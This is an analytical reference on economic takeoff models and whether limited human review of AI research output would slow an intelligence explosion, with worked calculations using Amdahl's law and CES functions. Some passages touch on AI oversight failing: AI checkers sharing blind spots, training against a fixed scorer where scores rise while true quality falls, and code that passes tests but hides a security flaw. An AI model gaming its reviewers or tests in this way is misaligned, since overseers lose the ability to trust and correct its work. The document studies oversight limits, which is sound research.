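Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop. A modeller could add human review as a step between the work AI submits and the work people approve. If a 1% rise in submissions raised approvals by only 0.5%, the loop would be half as strong. If reviewers were already at full capacity, extra submissions would produce no extra approvals, and the feedback would stop.

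Cunningham and colleagues do not draw this arrow, and they include review only as an unspecified part of human labour. They ask AI companies to publish more data on their research, including how spending divides between staff and compute, and how staff divide by seniority and role. They do not ask how much time staff spend checking AI's work.

#### Automatable work and automated work

Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatable once AI can do it as well and as cheaply as people, and automated only once companies hand over the work. Their equations have no variable for the gap between the two. Forethought's simulation has no such gap, since it starts on the day a company deploys ASARA. Mandatory human approval would keep work automatable but not automated, because AI could do the whole job but would still have to wait for a person to sign off.

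They discuss the gap again when they consider political and social barriers, which they think could stop an acceleration even if it were technically possible. Their main example is local opposition to data centres, which led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. This kind of barrier limits compute and doesn't involve reviewing research.

Cunningham and colleagues also discuss verification when explaining why progress might arrive in spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures. In their example, a system's total compute use is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI improves only one of them. If both use the same amount at first, unlimited progress on one can at most double the whole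 system's efficiency (calculated for this reference), as in Amdahl's law.

Resource-intensive checking could therefore end an acceleration even with no work waiting for reviewers. Humans don't necessarily do this checking. Testing a new architecture, for example, may take a large training run but very little human time.

#### Nine per cent against fifteen

To see whether the loop is already strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Historical data suggest that the third elasticity is about 6.5. The product of the elasticities therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

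The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point (a calculation for this reference).

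The 9% probably already includes some of the time spent on review, since engineers who estimate their own productivity are likely to count the hours they spend checking AI's code. Subtracting that time again would count it twice. A *worsening* shortage of reviewers would be a separate effect. If it halved the strength of the loop, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 31% per point (calculated for this reference).

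Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the elasticity has been rising. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the elasticity rose while companies could still hire reviewers or move staff to review, and the trend may not continue if they run out of people who can do it.

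### Chan and colleagues' frictions and their view of oversight

Of the four frictions introduced earlier, Chan and colleagues are most confident that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r in three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be high enough for progress to accelerate. But the uncertainty is wide, and in two of the areas the 90% interval extends below 1.

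Chan and colleagues use the averages of those estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This timing depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Ord caps λ at 1 and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase takes about three years instead of a year and a half (calculated for this report). Two models with the same result on whether progress accelerates can therefore differ greatly in how much time people have to check it.

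The evidence on the other frictions is weaker. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, say that the data constraint varies by field, and have no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes would slow progress. They consider training runs the most significant of these processes. A compulsory approval could also take months, but they don't discuss approvals as a friction.

The equations behind their calculation, given in the supplement, use the growth law from the start of this reference, with research labour proportional to software quality. For simplicity, they leave out limits on compute and data. AI supplies all the labour, and the equations include no term for human checking and no minimum time between rounds of improvement.

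The supplement also explains why the true r might differ from the estimates. For example, past gains may have depended on rapidly growing compute, and counts of published researchers may be a poor measure of research effort. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may fail with extremely large amounts of labour, citing Philip Trammell's work on how far research can run in parallel. They also warn that some problems must be solved in sequence. They do not mention review among these uncertainties, so it is absent from their calculation of how fast progress would accelerate.

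Human oversight appears instead in their discussion of risks, where they say that automation weakens it. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues add that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and that nobody yet knows how to rely on AI for oversight.

If they are right, review capacity is unlikely to grow by the 44% to 78% per doubling needed for acceleration when people must approve every result. Reviewers who insisted on understanding each result would keep falling further behind. They could keep up by approving work they didn't understand, but then review would no longer slow anything down or catch many mistakes.

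Chan and colleagues propose new checks. Governments could require independent evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally, make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Each of these could slow an intelligence explosion, and the limit on capabilities is designed to. They treat human review as an optional step for policymakers to add. They ask policymakers to weigh the drawbacks of delayed progress but do not estimate how long the delay would be.

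## Which models make checking AI work the limiting input?

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) centres on human checking and counts AI labour as productive only where people can afford to check it. But it models the whole economy, not takeoff, and AI does no research in it. A few takeoff models have a variable for checking results or fitting them together, but none ties that variable to a limited number of people.

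### Human time and two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu set total human time at 1 and divide it among four uses:

1 = T_m + T_nm + T_e + T_sim

T_m is time spent on measurable work, meaning tasks that data can capture well enough for AI to learn them. T_nm is time spent on all other work, including directing AI and checking its output. T_e is time spent on formal education, and T_sim is time spent on practice done mainly to learn. More compute increases AI labour, L_a, but these uses of human time always add up to 1.

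Every task has a cost to automate, c_A, which falls as compute and knowledge accumulate. It also has a cost to verify:

c_H = w t_fb / S_nm

- w is the reviewer's wage.
- t_fb is the feedback latency, or how long the true result of the work takes to show. It is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment.
- S_nm is the stock of human experience. Experienced reviewers can often tell how something will turn out without waiting to see.

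AI can profitably take over a task when c_A is below the wage. Checking is affordable when c_H is below B, the most a firm will pay for it. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

Suppose a reviewer earns $100 an hour, results take two hours to show, and S_nm is 4 (all invented numbers). Checking then costs $50, which a firm with a limit of $80 can afford. If experience fell by half, checking would cost $100 and the firm could no longer afford it. In this model, t_fb is not a review delay, because a longer latency makes checking more expensive but doesn't hold up the work.

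Automation can erode the experience that reviewers need. People gain it by doing measurable work or by practising, and they lose it at a rate d:

dS_nm/dt = T_m + T_sim − d S_nm

If AI cut measurable human work from 50% to 10% of all time while practice stayed at 10%, experience would eventually fall by two thirds and the cost to verify would triple (this report's calculation, with wages held constant). Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "Missing Junior Loop" because beginners lose the routine work that would have trained them, and they suggest replacing that work with simulated practice.

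More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper, because reviewers' fees may rise faster than their speed. If wages rose with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling a reviewer's experience would raise the cost of each check by 41% (calculated for this reference).

### Ten times the AI labour

The central equation adds up the labour available for measurable work:

L_m = T_m + s_v L_a

In this model, a person and a verified AI worker are interchangeable, and unverified AI labour contributes nothing. The example below, calculated for this reference with invented numbers, starts with 100 units of human labour and 1,000 units of AI labour. AI labour then grows tenfold while the share that can be verified falls.

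| | Start | s_v falls to 0.2 | s_v falls to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour (L_a) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Verifiable share (s_v) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Verified AI labour | 600 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Productive labour (L_m) | 700 | 2,100 | 700 |
| Unverified AI labour | 400 | 8,000 | 9,400 |
| Drain on resources (X_A) | 40 | 800 | 940 |

In the middle case, running ten times as many AI workers gives firms only three times the productive labour, and in the last case it gives them none.

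The bottom row comes from the equation

X_A = (1−τ)(1−s_v) L_a

where τ is alignment, or how closely AI does what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. The example uses 0.9. Catalini, Hui and Wu subtract X_A from the output that people could otherwise consume or invest. One of their examples is a codebase that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. It took real resources to write, and the damage comes later.

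In the model, firms don't have to wait for a reviewer. If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm will often deploy AI anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Verification therefore limits useful output more than activity. An AI company that behaved this way could run more experiments every month and still learn little from them if many were based on faulty results.

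In the model, AI deployment waits for review only if a policy requires it. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose limiting the total drain, which caps how much AI labour firms may deploy. With a limit of 400 in the example, firms could deploy up to 10,000 units of AI labour when s_v is 0.6, but only 5,000 when it falls to 0.2 (calculated for this reference). This reference therefore classifies review in the model as an optional step that becomes a binding limit once someone imposes the cap.

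### A weaker limit than the text describes

Catalini, Hui and Wu write that society's capacity for verification strictly caps economic value. Their equations imply something weaker, for two reasons.

The formula for s_v depends on the cost of checking one task, not on the number of tasks to check. In the model, a firm that can afford to check one contract can therefore check a million without using up any T_nm. Verified AI labour can grow without limit as long as s_v stays above zero. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect in their discussion that reviewers will fall behind, so that firms check only samples and the verifiable share heads towards zero, but the formula has no term for this.

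The other reason is how they combine the two kinds of labour:

L_E = (S_nm T_nm)^(1−α) × L_m^α

L_E is effective labour, and α is the weight on measurable work. This is the CES function with ρ at 0, the case without a ceiling. If people spent half as much time directing and checking, s_v would stay the same, but effective labour would fall by 29% with α at 0.5. Doubling L_m would make up the loss (both results were calculated for this reference). The test of halving the number of reviewers therefore shows that their work is valuable, but that it does not set the pace regardless of how much AI labour there is.

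Verified AI labour would have a real ceiling only if each unit of AI labour used up v units of experienced checking, the condition suggested earlier for GATE. The ceiling would then be S_nm T_nm / v.

The model also can't show how review affects takeoff. In its equation for the growth of knowledge, all research effort is human time, so AI never speeds up the research that improves AI.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that unverified work is worthless. Even with perfect alignment, unverified AI labour no longer drains resources but still adds nothing to L_m, although a lot of unchecked code works in practice. If unverified labour were worth half as much as verified labour, the tenfold expansion in the middle column would multiply productive labour by 6.8 instead of three (calculated for this reference).

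### Does checking have to stay scarce?

The argument that verification becomes the bottleneck assumes that human time does not scale, which is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, for example when a program can run a set of tests, Catalini, Hui and Wu count it as execution, which AI can do. T_nm then includes only the checks that still need people. How much of AI R&D those checks make up is an empirical question.

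*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks checks by how well they guarantee a correct result and how hard they are to game. Formal proof ranks highest, and a language model judging its own output ranks lowest. Most research by AI agents is in areas where only the weaker checks are available. In AI R&D, a machine can time a piece of training code, but it is much harder to check whether a research direction is worth a year of effort.

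In mathematics, machines already do a large part of the checking. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that others did not, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. People still had to check the work that no machine had verified.

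AI can also reduce the number of proofs that human experts have to review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one step proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. The system aims to discard invalid proofs while losing as few valid ones as possible. Experts confirmed findings it made in mathematical papers and in proposed solutions to open problems. If 10 of every 100 proofs are valid, and a filter keeps all 10 but removes 80% of the rest, experts have to read 28 proofs instead of 100. This is like having 3.6 times as many experts (calculated for this reference with invented rates).

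Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that AI checking is cheap, so they set the cost of verification to the lower of the human cost and the compute cost of an AI check. But they assume that AI checking creates false confidence, because an AI checker tends to have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. In their equations, AI checking multiplies the rate at which alignment decays by a factor far above 1.

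That factor is an assumption, and it should depend on how similar the checker is to the system it checks. Suppose AI gets 10% of results wrong. If a checker misses a fifth of the errors, 2% of all results are undetected errors. If the checker shares most of the first system's blind spots and misses four fifths, 8% are (calculations for this reference). The second checker is much worse but still better than none, provided people don't become less careful because they think the check is reliable.

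Simulations in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) also suggest that a mediocre checker has some value. A checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality achieved about half the gain of a perfect checker when picking the best of 4,096 candidates. The paper warns, however, that this gain may not survive heavy optimisation. In earlier work it cites, researchers trained AI against a fixed model that scored its answers. The scores kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell. A lab that trains its AI researchers to satisfy an AI reviewer could have the same problem.

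Stricter checking does not always help. In a test of automated research in two domains, *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) found that one of the checks did almost nothing, because the proposals within a session tended to pass or fail together, depending on whether the model could use the interface correctly. A stress test helped only where constraints were tight. The evidence suggested fixing the lack of variety in the proposals first, and in one domain even adding random proposals would have improved the result. Extra reviewers would add little to work like this.

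### Restrepo's model and the replies to it

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the long run. Restrepo's is also an economy-wide growth model, and it assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/m

where L is human labour, Q is the compute spent on the task, and m is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue unhindered without it. As compute expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep only supplementary work. Output then grows in line with compute, and the share of income that goes to labour falls to zero.

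Human checking could limit growth in this model only if it were a bottleneck that no amount of compute could replace, and Restrepo's assumptions rule that out. Catalini, Hui and Wu object that deploying more AI without more oversight produces the drain described above, so people will still be needed. The disagreement is about whether m is finite for checking. If it is, enough compute eventually replaces the reviewers, but m is in effect infinite if AI checks are never trustworthy enough or the law requires a person.

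Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, studies physical work, such as handling objects, which is easy for people but takes robots enormous amounts of compute. In one numerical example, physical tasks need ten million times as much compute as cognitive ones. AI takes over the cognitive tasks after about 11.5 years and the physical ones after about 92, so a very large compute requirement only delays full automation. If m is infinite for some essential task, meaning AI can never do it, people keep a constant share of income.

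The same algebra works for a signature that the law reserves for people. In Bara's version, output grows at

(1−β) × growth of compute + β × growth of the human input

where β is the weight on work that only people can do. If mandatory review had a weight of 0.1, compute grew 20% a year and the reviewers never became more numerous or productive, output would grow about 18% a year (a calculation for this reference). Review would slow growth for good without stopping it. As in the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu, the reason is that ρ is 0.

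In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous debate possible. Restrepo's definition, like the definition of ASARA, also excludes human reviewers from the start.

### Jones's weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti combine tasks more strictly, treating production as a chain whose weakest links hold back the rest (ρ below 0). Their model covers the production of goods and ideas across the economy, and they base it on past US growth. They attribute about half of that growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

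The idea also applies to research. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks. Choosing a hypothesis and reviewing a result are different tasks, but both are small parts of research that everything else depends on.

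Catalini, Hui and Wu call verification the ultimate weak link. They argue that if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would still prevent explosive growth. That conclusion follows from the weak-links model if the 1% stays with people permanently, but not from their own production function, which has no ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti include review only indirectly, as one of many possible links that AI can take over. Their results depend heavily on how soon automation happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two of them: output about 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in a blog post about the model, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least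 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner. Weak links therefore don't rule out a fast takeoff if automation is quick enough, as Davidson and colleagues also found.

### Parallel research and the work of integration

A takeoff model from Epoch AI includes a limit that is closer to review (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

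The standard growth law allows for some duplicated effort through λ, but it still lets progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers joined a robot factory today, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements several times over.

Trammell therefore sets effective research equal to the scarcer of raw inputs, such as researchers and compute, and "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide, carry out, coordinate and integrate the work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 100 of them productively. Adding another 1,000 would not increase its effective research, but better coordination tools might let it use 150.

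What happens after AI takes over all the research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models are right and it makes no difference.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

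Integration and review overlap, but they are different tasks. An engineer merging a change into a shared codebase has to make it fit with everyone else's changes (integration) and decide whether it is good enough to accept (review). A lab could do either without the other, for example by having an AI system combine results that nobody had checked.

In Trammell's model, AI can supply the integration. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate their work, are one of his examples of parallelization technology. AIs doing research may also be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AIs replace human researchers, followed by a new limit that further research can raise.

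Human reviewers are different because research doesn't automatically produce more of them. If people had to integrate or approve everything and their capacity never grew, progress would be slower than in any of Trammell's three cases, for the same reason as with a constant workforce. This extension of the model was made for this reference. In the model as it stands, halving the number of reviewers changes nothing unless people are part of the parallelization technology.

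Nobody has good estimates of how fast this technology improves. Trammell thinks it usually kept up in the past, so the main constraint was too few researchers. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the experiment with a fixed team of human reviewers would show how much sooner extra agents stop helping when people have to approve the work.

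### Checking variables in models of AI research

Some models of AI-driven discovery include the cost of verification but don't project takeoff. In *NOVA* (2026), each candidate discovery costs money to generate and to verify. If generating one cost $1 and verifying it cost $99, a budget of $10,000 would cover 100 candidates. Free generation would raise that to only 101 (calculated for this reference). *NOVA* calls this a "verification-dominated regime", but the verifier could be a machine, and the discoveries don't feed back into better AI. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) derives limits on what anyone can learn from plentiful, cheap material when the budget for checking it is fixed, but it has no growth equation.

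In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) models research in any field using three main features: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Human review could be one of the bottlenecks.

Among takeoff models, Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* comes closest to an explicit review term. Burtsev calls it operational closure, χ, and defines it as the fraction of AI's potential contribution to research that survives evaluation, integration and the rest of the development process. Progress amplifies itself when

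χ a / σ > 1

Here a is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Halving χ halves the strength of the feedback.

Burtsev lists human review among the bottlenecks that could tighten as AI produces more research, which would lower χ. In the simulations, however, χ depends only on capability. It rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves, so losses in the development process shrink when people would have the most to check.

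This assumption can determine the result. In one scenario, where a = 3, χa/σ peaks slightly above 1. If χ stayed at 0.5, the ratio would start at 0.75 and only fall, so progress would never amplify itself. AGI would arrive after about 16 years instead of 12.9, and superintelligence after about 42 years instead of 24.7 (calculations for this reference from Burtsev's equations). The dates mean little, because Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration and set AGI at 2050 in the version without feedback.

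Li and colleagues give oversight an equation of its own. They split AI labour between research that makes AI more capable and work on oversight, which includes alignment, control and monitoring. With a constant share θ going to oversight, the model becomes

dA/dt = c A^(1−β) [(1−θ) k A]^λ

dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) (θ k A)^(λ_S)

A is capability and S is the quality of oversight. The other symbols are constants, and those with a subscript S apply to oversight. Whether oversight keeps pace with capability depends almost entirely on the exponents. Changing θ shifts the dates but, except in one borderline case, doesn't change whether oversight keeps pace in the long run.

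Oversight takes labour away from research in this model, so it slows capability growth. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, including a λ of 1.40. With that value, devoting a constant 10% of research labour to oversight would lengthen the time to the explosion by about 16% (calculated for this reference). To stop growth from accelerating, the share would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable.

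But AI does all of this oversight, and S does not appear in the equation for A. Capability grows just as fast if oversight falls far behind, because each round of research can use earlier results without waiting for them to be checked.

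## How much slower is progress if people must check the work?

If human review takes 10% of research time and can't go any faster, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold. None of the takeoff models discussed so far includes this limit, but it is easy to add to their equations. Figures below without a named source are calculations for this reference. They cover how much work people can check, not the minimum time a check takes.

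### Amdahl's law with a review term

Let s be the share of research time that goes to human review before AI speeds anything up, and let k be how many times faster AI makes everything else. Amdahl's law then gives a speed-up of

S = 1 / [s + (1−s)/k]

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of them for review, and AI makes the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster. The project now takes 10.9 hours, so it goes about 9 times faster. If review took only 1 of the 100 hours, the project would take 1.99 hours and go about 50 times faster. In the first case, making the other work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, because review already takes up 92% of the 10.9 hours.

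Even if everything else took no time, S could not exceed 1/s, so a multiplier of M requires a review share of at most 1/M. The table applies this limit to the multipliers in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Largest possible review share | Review in a 40-hour week of original research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
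| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

These shares are upper limits because they assume AI makes the other work infinitely faster. If AI made that work 100 times faster, a multiplier of 25 would require a share of at most 3%.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, the superhuman coder makes coding 100 times faster but research only five times faster. By Amdahl's law, this means that about 19% of research time doesn't speed up. Review would have to fit into that 19%, along with waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, and then into 4% by the next milestone.

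Anthropic describes a future in which people still set research directions and judge results, yet companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Those two tasks together could make up at most 1% of the original work if 100 people are to do the work of 10,000, and at most 0.1% if they are to do the work of 100,000.

It is also possible to estimate the extra calendar time. Each year of human-only research contains s years of review, which AI can't shorten. If a gap between milestones needs H years of human-only research and would take T years with AI and no review, it takes

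sH + (1−s)T

years with review. Going from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence needs 114 human-only years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case, which AI compresses into about five and a half months. A review share of 1% would stretch that to 19 months, and a share of 10% to almost 12 years. The range is very wide, because the human-only time is so uncertain. If the last gap needed 2.4 years of human research instead of 95, a 1% share would add only nine days to it.

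All of these figures assume that each unit of progress needs as much checking as before. If AI chose experiments so well that each unit of progress needed a tenth as much checking, a 4% review share would also be compatible with a multiplier of 250.

### When a lab can make do with less checking

Amdahl's law leaves no room for a lab to economise on review. The CES function does, through ρ. With review capacity V and all other research work X both set to 1 at the start, the pace of research is

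Y = [s V^ρ + (1−s) X^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is review's share of research costs. If ρ is below 0 and V stays at 1 while X grows without limit, X^ρ shrinks toward zero, leaving a ceiling of s^(1/ρ).

| ρ | Pace with X × 100 (s = 10%) | Pace with X × 10,000 (s = 10%) | Ceiling (s = 10%) | Ceiling (s = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 28 | 84 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −0.2 | 49 | 1,190 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
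| 0 | 63 | 3,980 | none | none |

The top row reproduces Amdahl's law. For a separate review team of fixed size, a ceiling of 10 means that the lab can get at most ten times as much progress out of each hour of checking. When ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is so high that progress would probably hit some other limit first. The ceiling can also be much lower than in the table, because s^(1/ρ) approaches 1 as ρ falls far below −1. In that limit, reviewers are already fully busy and must give every result the same check as before, so progress cannot speed up at all.

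Forethought published the same kind of sensitivity analysis, with compute as the scarce input and a weight of 50%. Progress can speed up by at most a factor of 102 if ρ is −0.15, and 1,024 if ρ is −0.1. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible and thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because AI researchers could run smaller experiments and stop bad ones early.

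Those reasons don't apply as well to review, since people still have to read the results of small experiments. Forethought also argues that ρ tends to be higher in the long run, because organisations find new ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. This argument is more relevant to review. A lab could adapt its review process in this way, except where the law prescribes the process, and fast-thinking AI could help it do so in weeks.

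### How long would acceleration last?

Limited review capacity puts a ceiling on the pace of research. It can also end the acceleration long before research gets near that ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

The simplest case is ρ = 0, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, where Y = V^s X^(1−s). Putting this into the growth law, with V fixed and X growing in line with software efficiency A, gives a growth rate proportional to

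A^((1−s)λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if (1−s)λ is larger than β. Dividing both by β turns the condition into (1−s)r > 1, or

s < 1 − 1/r

Review therefore lowers the returns to research from r to (1−s)r. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* has a condition of the same form for its in-between case, with compute in place of reviewers.

If r is 1.2, as in Forethought's simulation, progress keeps accelerating only when review makes up less than about 17% of research labour. If r is 1.9, at the top of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the limit is 47%. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for the efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do, which would lower the limit to 6.5%. In 44% of Tadepalli's simulations this figure is below 1, so progress would not accelerate even without review.

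Review slows progress below the threshold too. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency took about 7% less time than the last. With a review share of 10%, that saving drops to under 3%, and ten doublings take 19% longer than they would without review. With a share of 20%, each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, and ten doublings take 43% longer than without review.

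When ρ is below 0, the same threshold applies, but to review's *current* share of effort. This share rises as AI labour outgrows the reviewers. The ratio of review to everything else starts at s/(1−s) and grows by a factor of A^(−ρ), with A set to 1 at the start. Acceleration ends when the ratio reaches r−1, which happens at

A = [(r−1)(1−s)/s]^(−1/ρ)

The table shows how many times more efficient software becomes before that point.

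| ρ | s = 10%, r = 1.2 | s = 10%, r = 1.9 | s = 1%, r = 1.2 | s = 1%, r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 20 | 89 |
| −0.5 | 3.2 | 66 | 390 | 7,900 |
| −0.2 | 19 | 35,000 | 3 million | 5.6 billion |

In the top left case, acceleration ends before software efficiency has doubled once. Ten doublings take 3.5 times as long as they would without review. By the end, efficiency is growing at about an eighth of its initial rate, even though research effort is almost ten times higher. Without review, the growth rate would have doubled. In the bottom right case, review makes no practical difference.

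The formula may also explain a claim about compute. Epoch AI wrote that a ρ of −0.4 would end a software intelligence explosion after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and Forethought wasn't sure where the figure came from. With compute's weight at 50%, the formula gives the same result for any r below about 3.5.

### Can labs get round the limit?

People who doubt that review would hold back AI research have several replies. Labs could check only a sample, hire more reviewers or give them better tools, and better AI might need less checking in the first place. All of these change V, which works out as

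V = (number of reviewers × checking done by each) / (checking needed per unit of AI work)

Multiplying review capacity V by a constant multiplies both the ceiling and the level of software efficiency A at which acceleration ends by that constant, so each doubling of V lets acceleration continue through one more doubling of A. The ceiling disappears only if V keeps growing. If V grows as A^v, progress can keep accelerating only when v is above 1/r, the same condition worked out earlier for AI tools that help reviewers.

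| Reply | What happens to V | What happens to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed percentage of results | Rises once | Rises once |
| Check a fixed number of results | Grows in line with AI output | Disappears, but only for checks of average quality |
| Move existing staff to review | Rises once, by at most 1/s | Rises once |
| Hire reviewers at a steady rate | Grows with time | No ceiling, but no lasting acceleration |
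| Use tools that save a fixed share of reviewers' time | Rises once | Rises once |
| Rely on tools or AI reliability that keep improving | Grows as A^v | No ceiling; acceleration lasts if v > 1/r |

#### Checking a sample

If reviewers check one result in ten instead of every result, V rises tenfold. With s at 10% and ρ at −1, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100 and stays there. If a lab checked the same number of results each month, however many the AI produced, there would be no ceiling, because V would grow as fast as X.

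Checking a random sample is good enough for some purposes. If people check 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all results are wrong, whether the AI produced 10,000 results or a million. Sampling is more useful when AIs share weaknesses. Trammell notes that copies of the same AI model have highly correlated biases, so one mistake may recur in many places. If a mistake affects 1% of results, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an example of it.

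But up to 10,000 of a million results could still be wrong, and the chance that the sample includes any particular error is 0.03%. Sampling therefore works for ordinary experiments, where a few mistakes do little harm, but much less well for changes that could each ruin a training run or open a security hole.

#### More reviewers

Moving people from other work into review can multiply review capacity by at most 1/s, assuming they review as well as the existing reviewers. This is why Tadepalli's ceiling, s^(1/ρ − 1) in the notation used here, is higher than the one above. Even if every result needs the same amount of checking, reassigning people allows a tenfold speed-up, the same as Amdahl's figure. A lab can do this only once, because it then has nobody left to reassign.

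Hiring can go on for longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the number of reviewers kept tripling every year, progress would have no fixed limit. Review would still limit its speed, and software efficiency would eventually double r times for every doubling of reviewers. With r at 1.2, efficiency would grow about 3.7-fold a year. This growth is fast but doesn't accelerate. The growth law gives essentially the same result for research before automation, when progress depended on hiring researchers. If a team of 1,000 reviewers tripled every year, it would have 59 million members after ten years.

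#### Better tools for reviewers

Amdahl's law also applies within each review. Suppose a reviewer spends 50 minutes finding out what the AI did and 10 minutes deciding whether to accept it. A perfect summary would save the 50 minutes and make the reviewer six times as productive. After that, tools could help only by shortening the decision.

If r is 1.2, lasting acceleration would require the 78% gain per doubling calculated earlier, but people have not usually improved as fast as machines. Jones and Tonetti find that in the US economy, capital productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, since few of those workers had tools that improved as quickly as AI does.

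#### Work that needs less checking

*The Novelty Bottleneck* presents one of the few published models with an explicit term for human verification. In its simulations, people spend effort telling the AI what they want and checking what it does. If the AI can infer none of their intentions, they spend 1.05 units of effort per decision. If it can infer 99% of them, they spend 0.06, of which 0.05 is checking. Because the simulation keeps checking effort constant, human effort would fall by a factor of only 21 even if the AI inferred their intentions perfectly.

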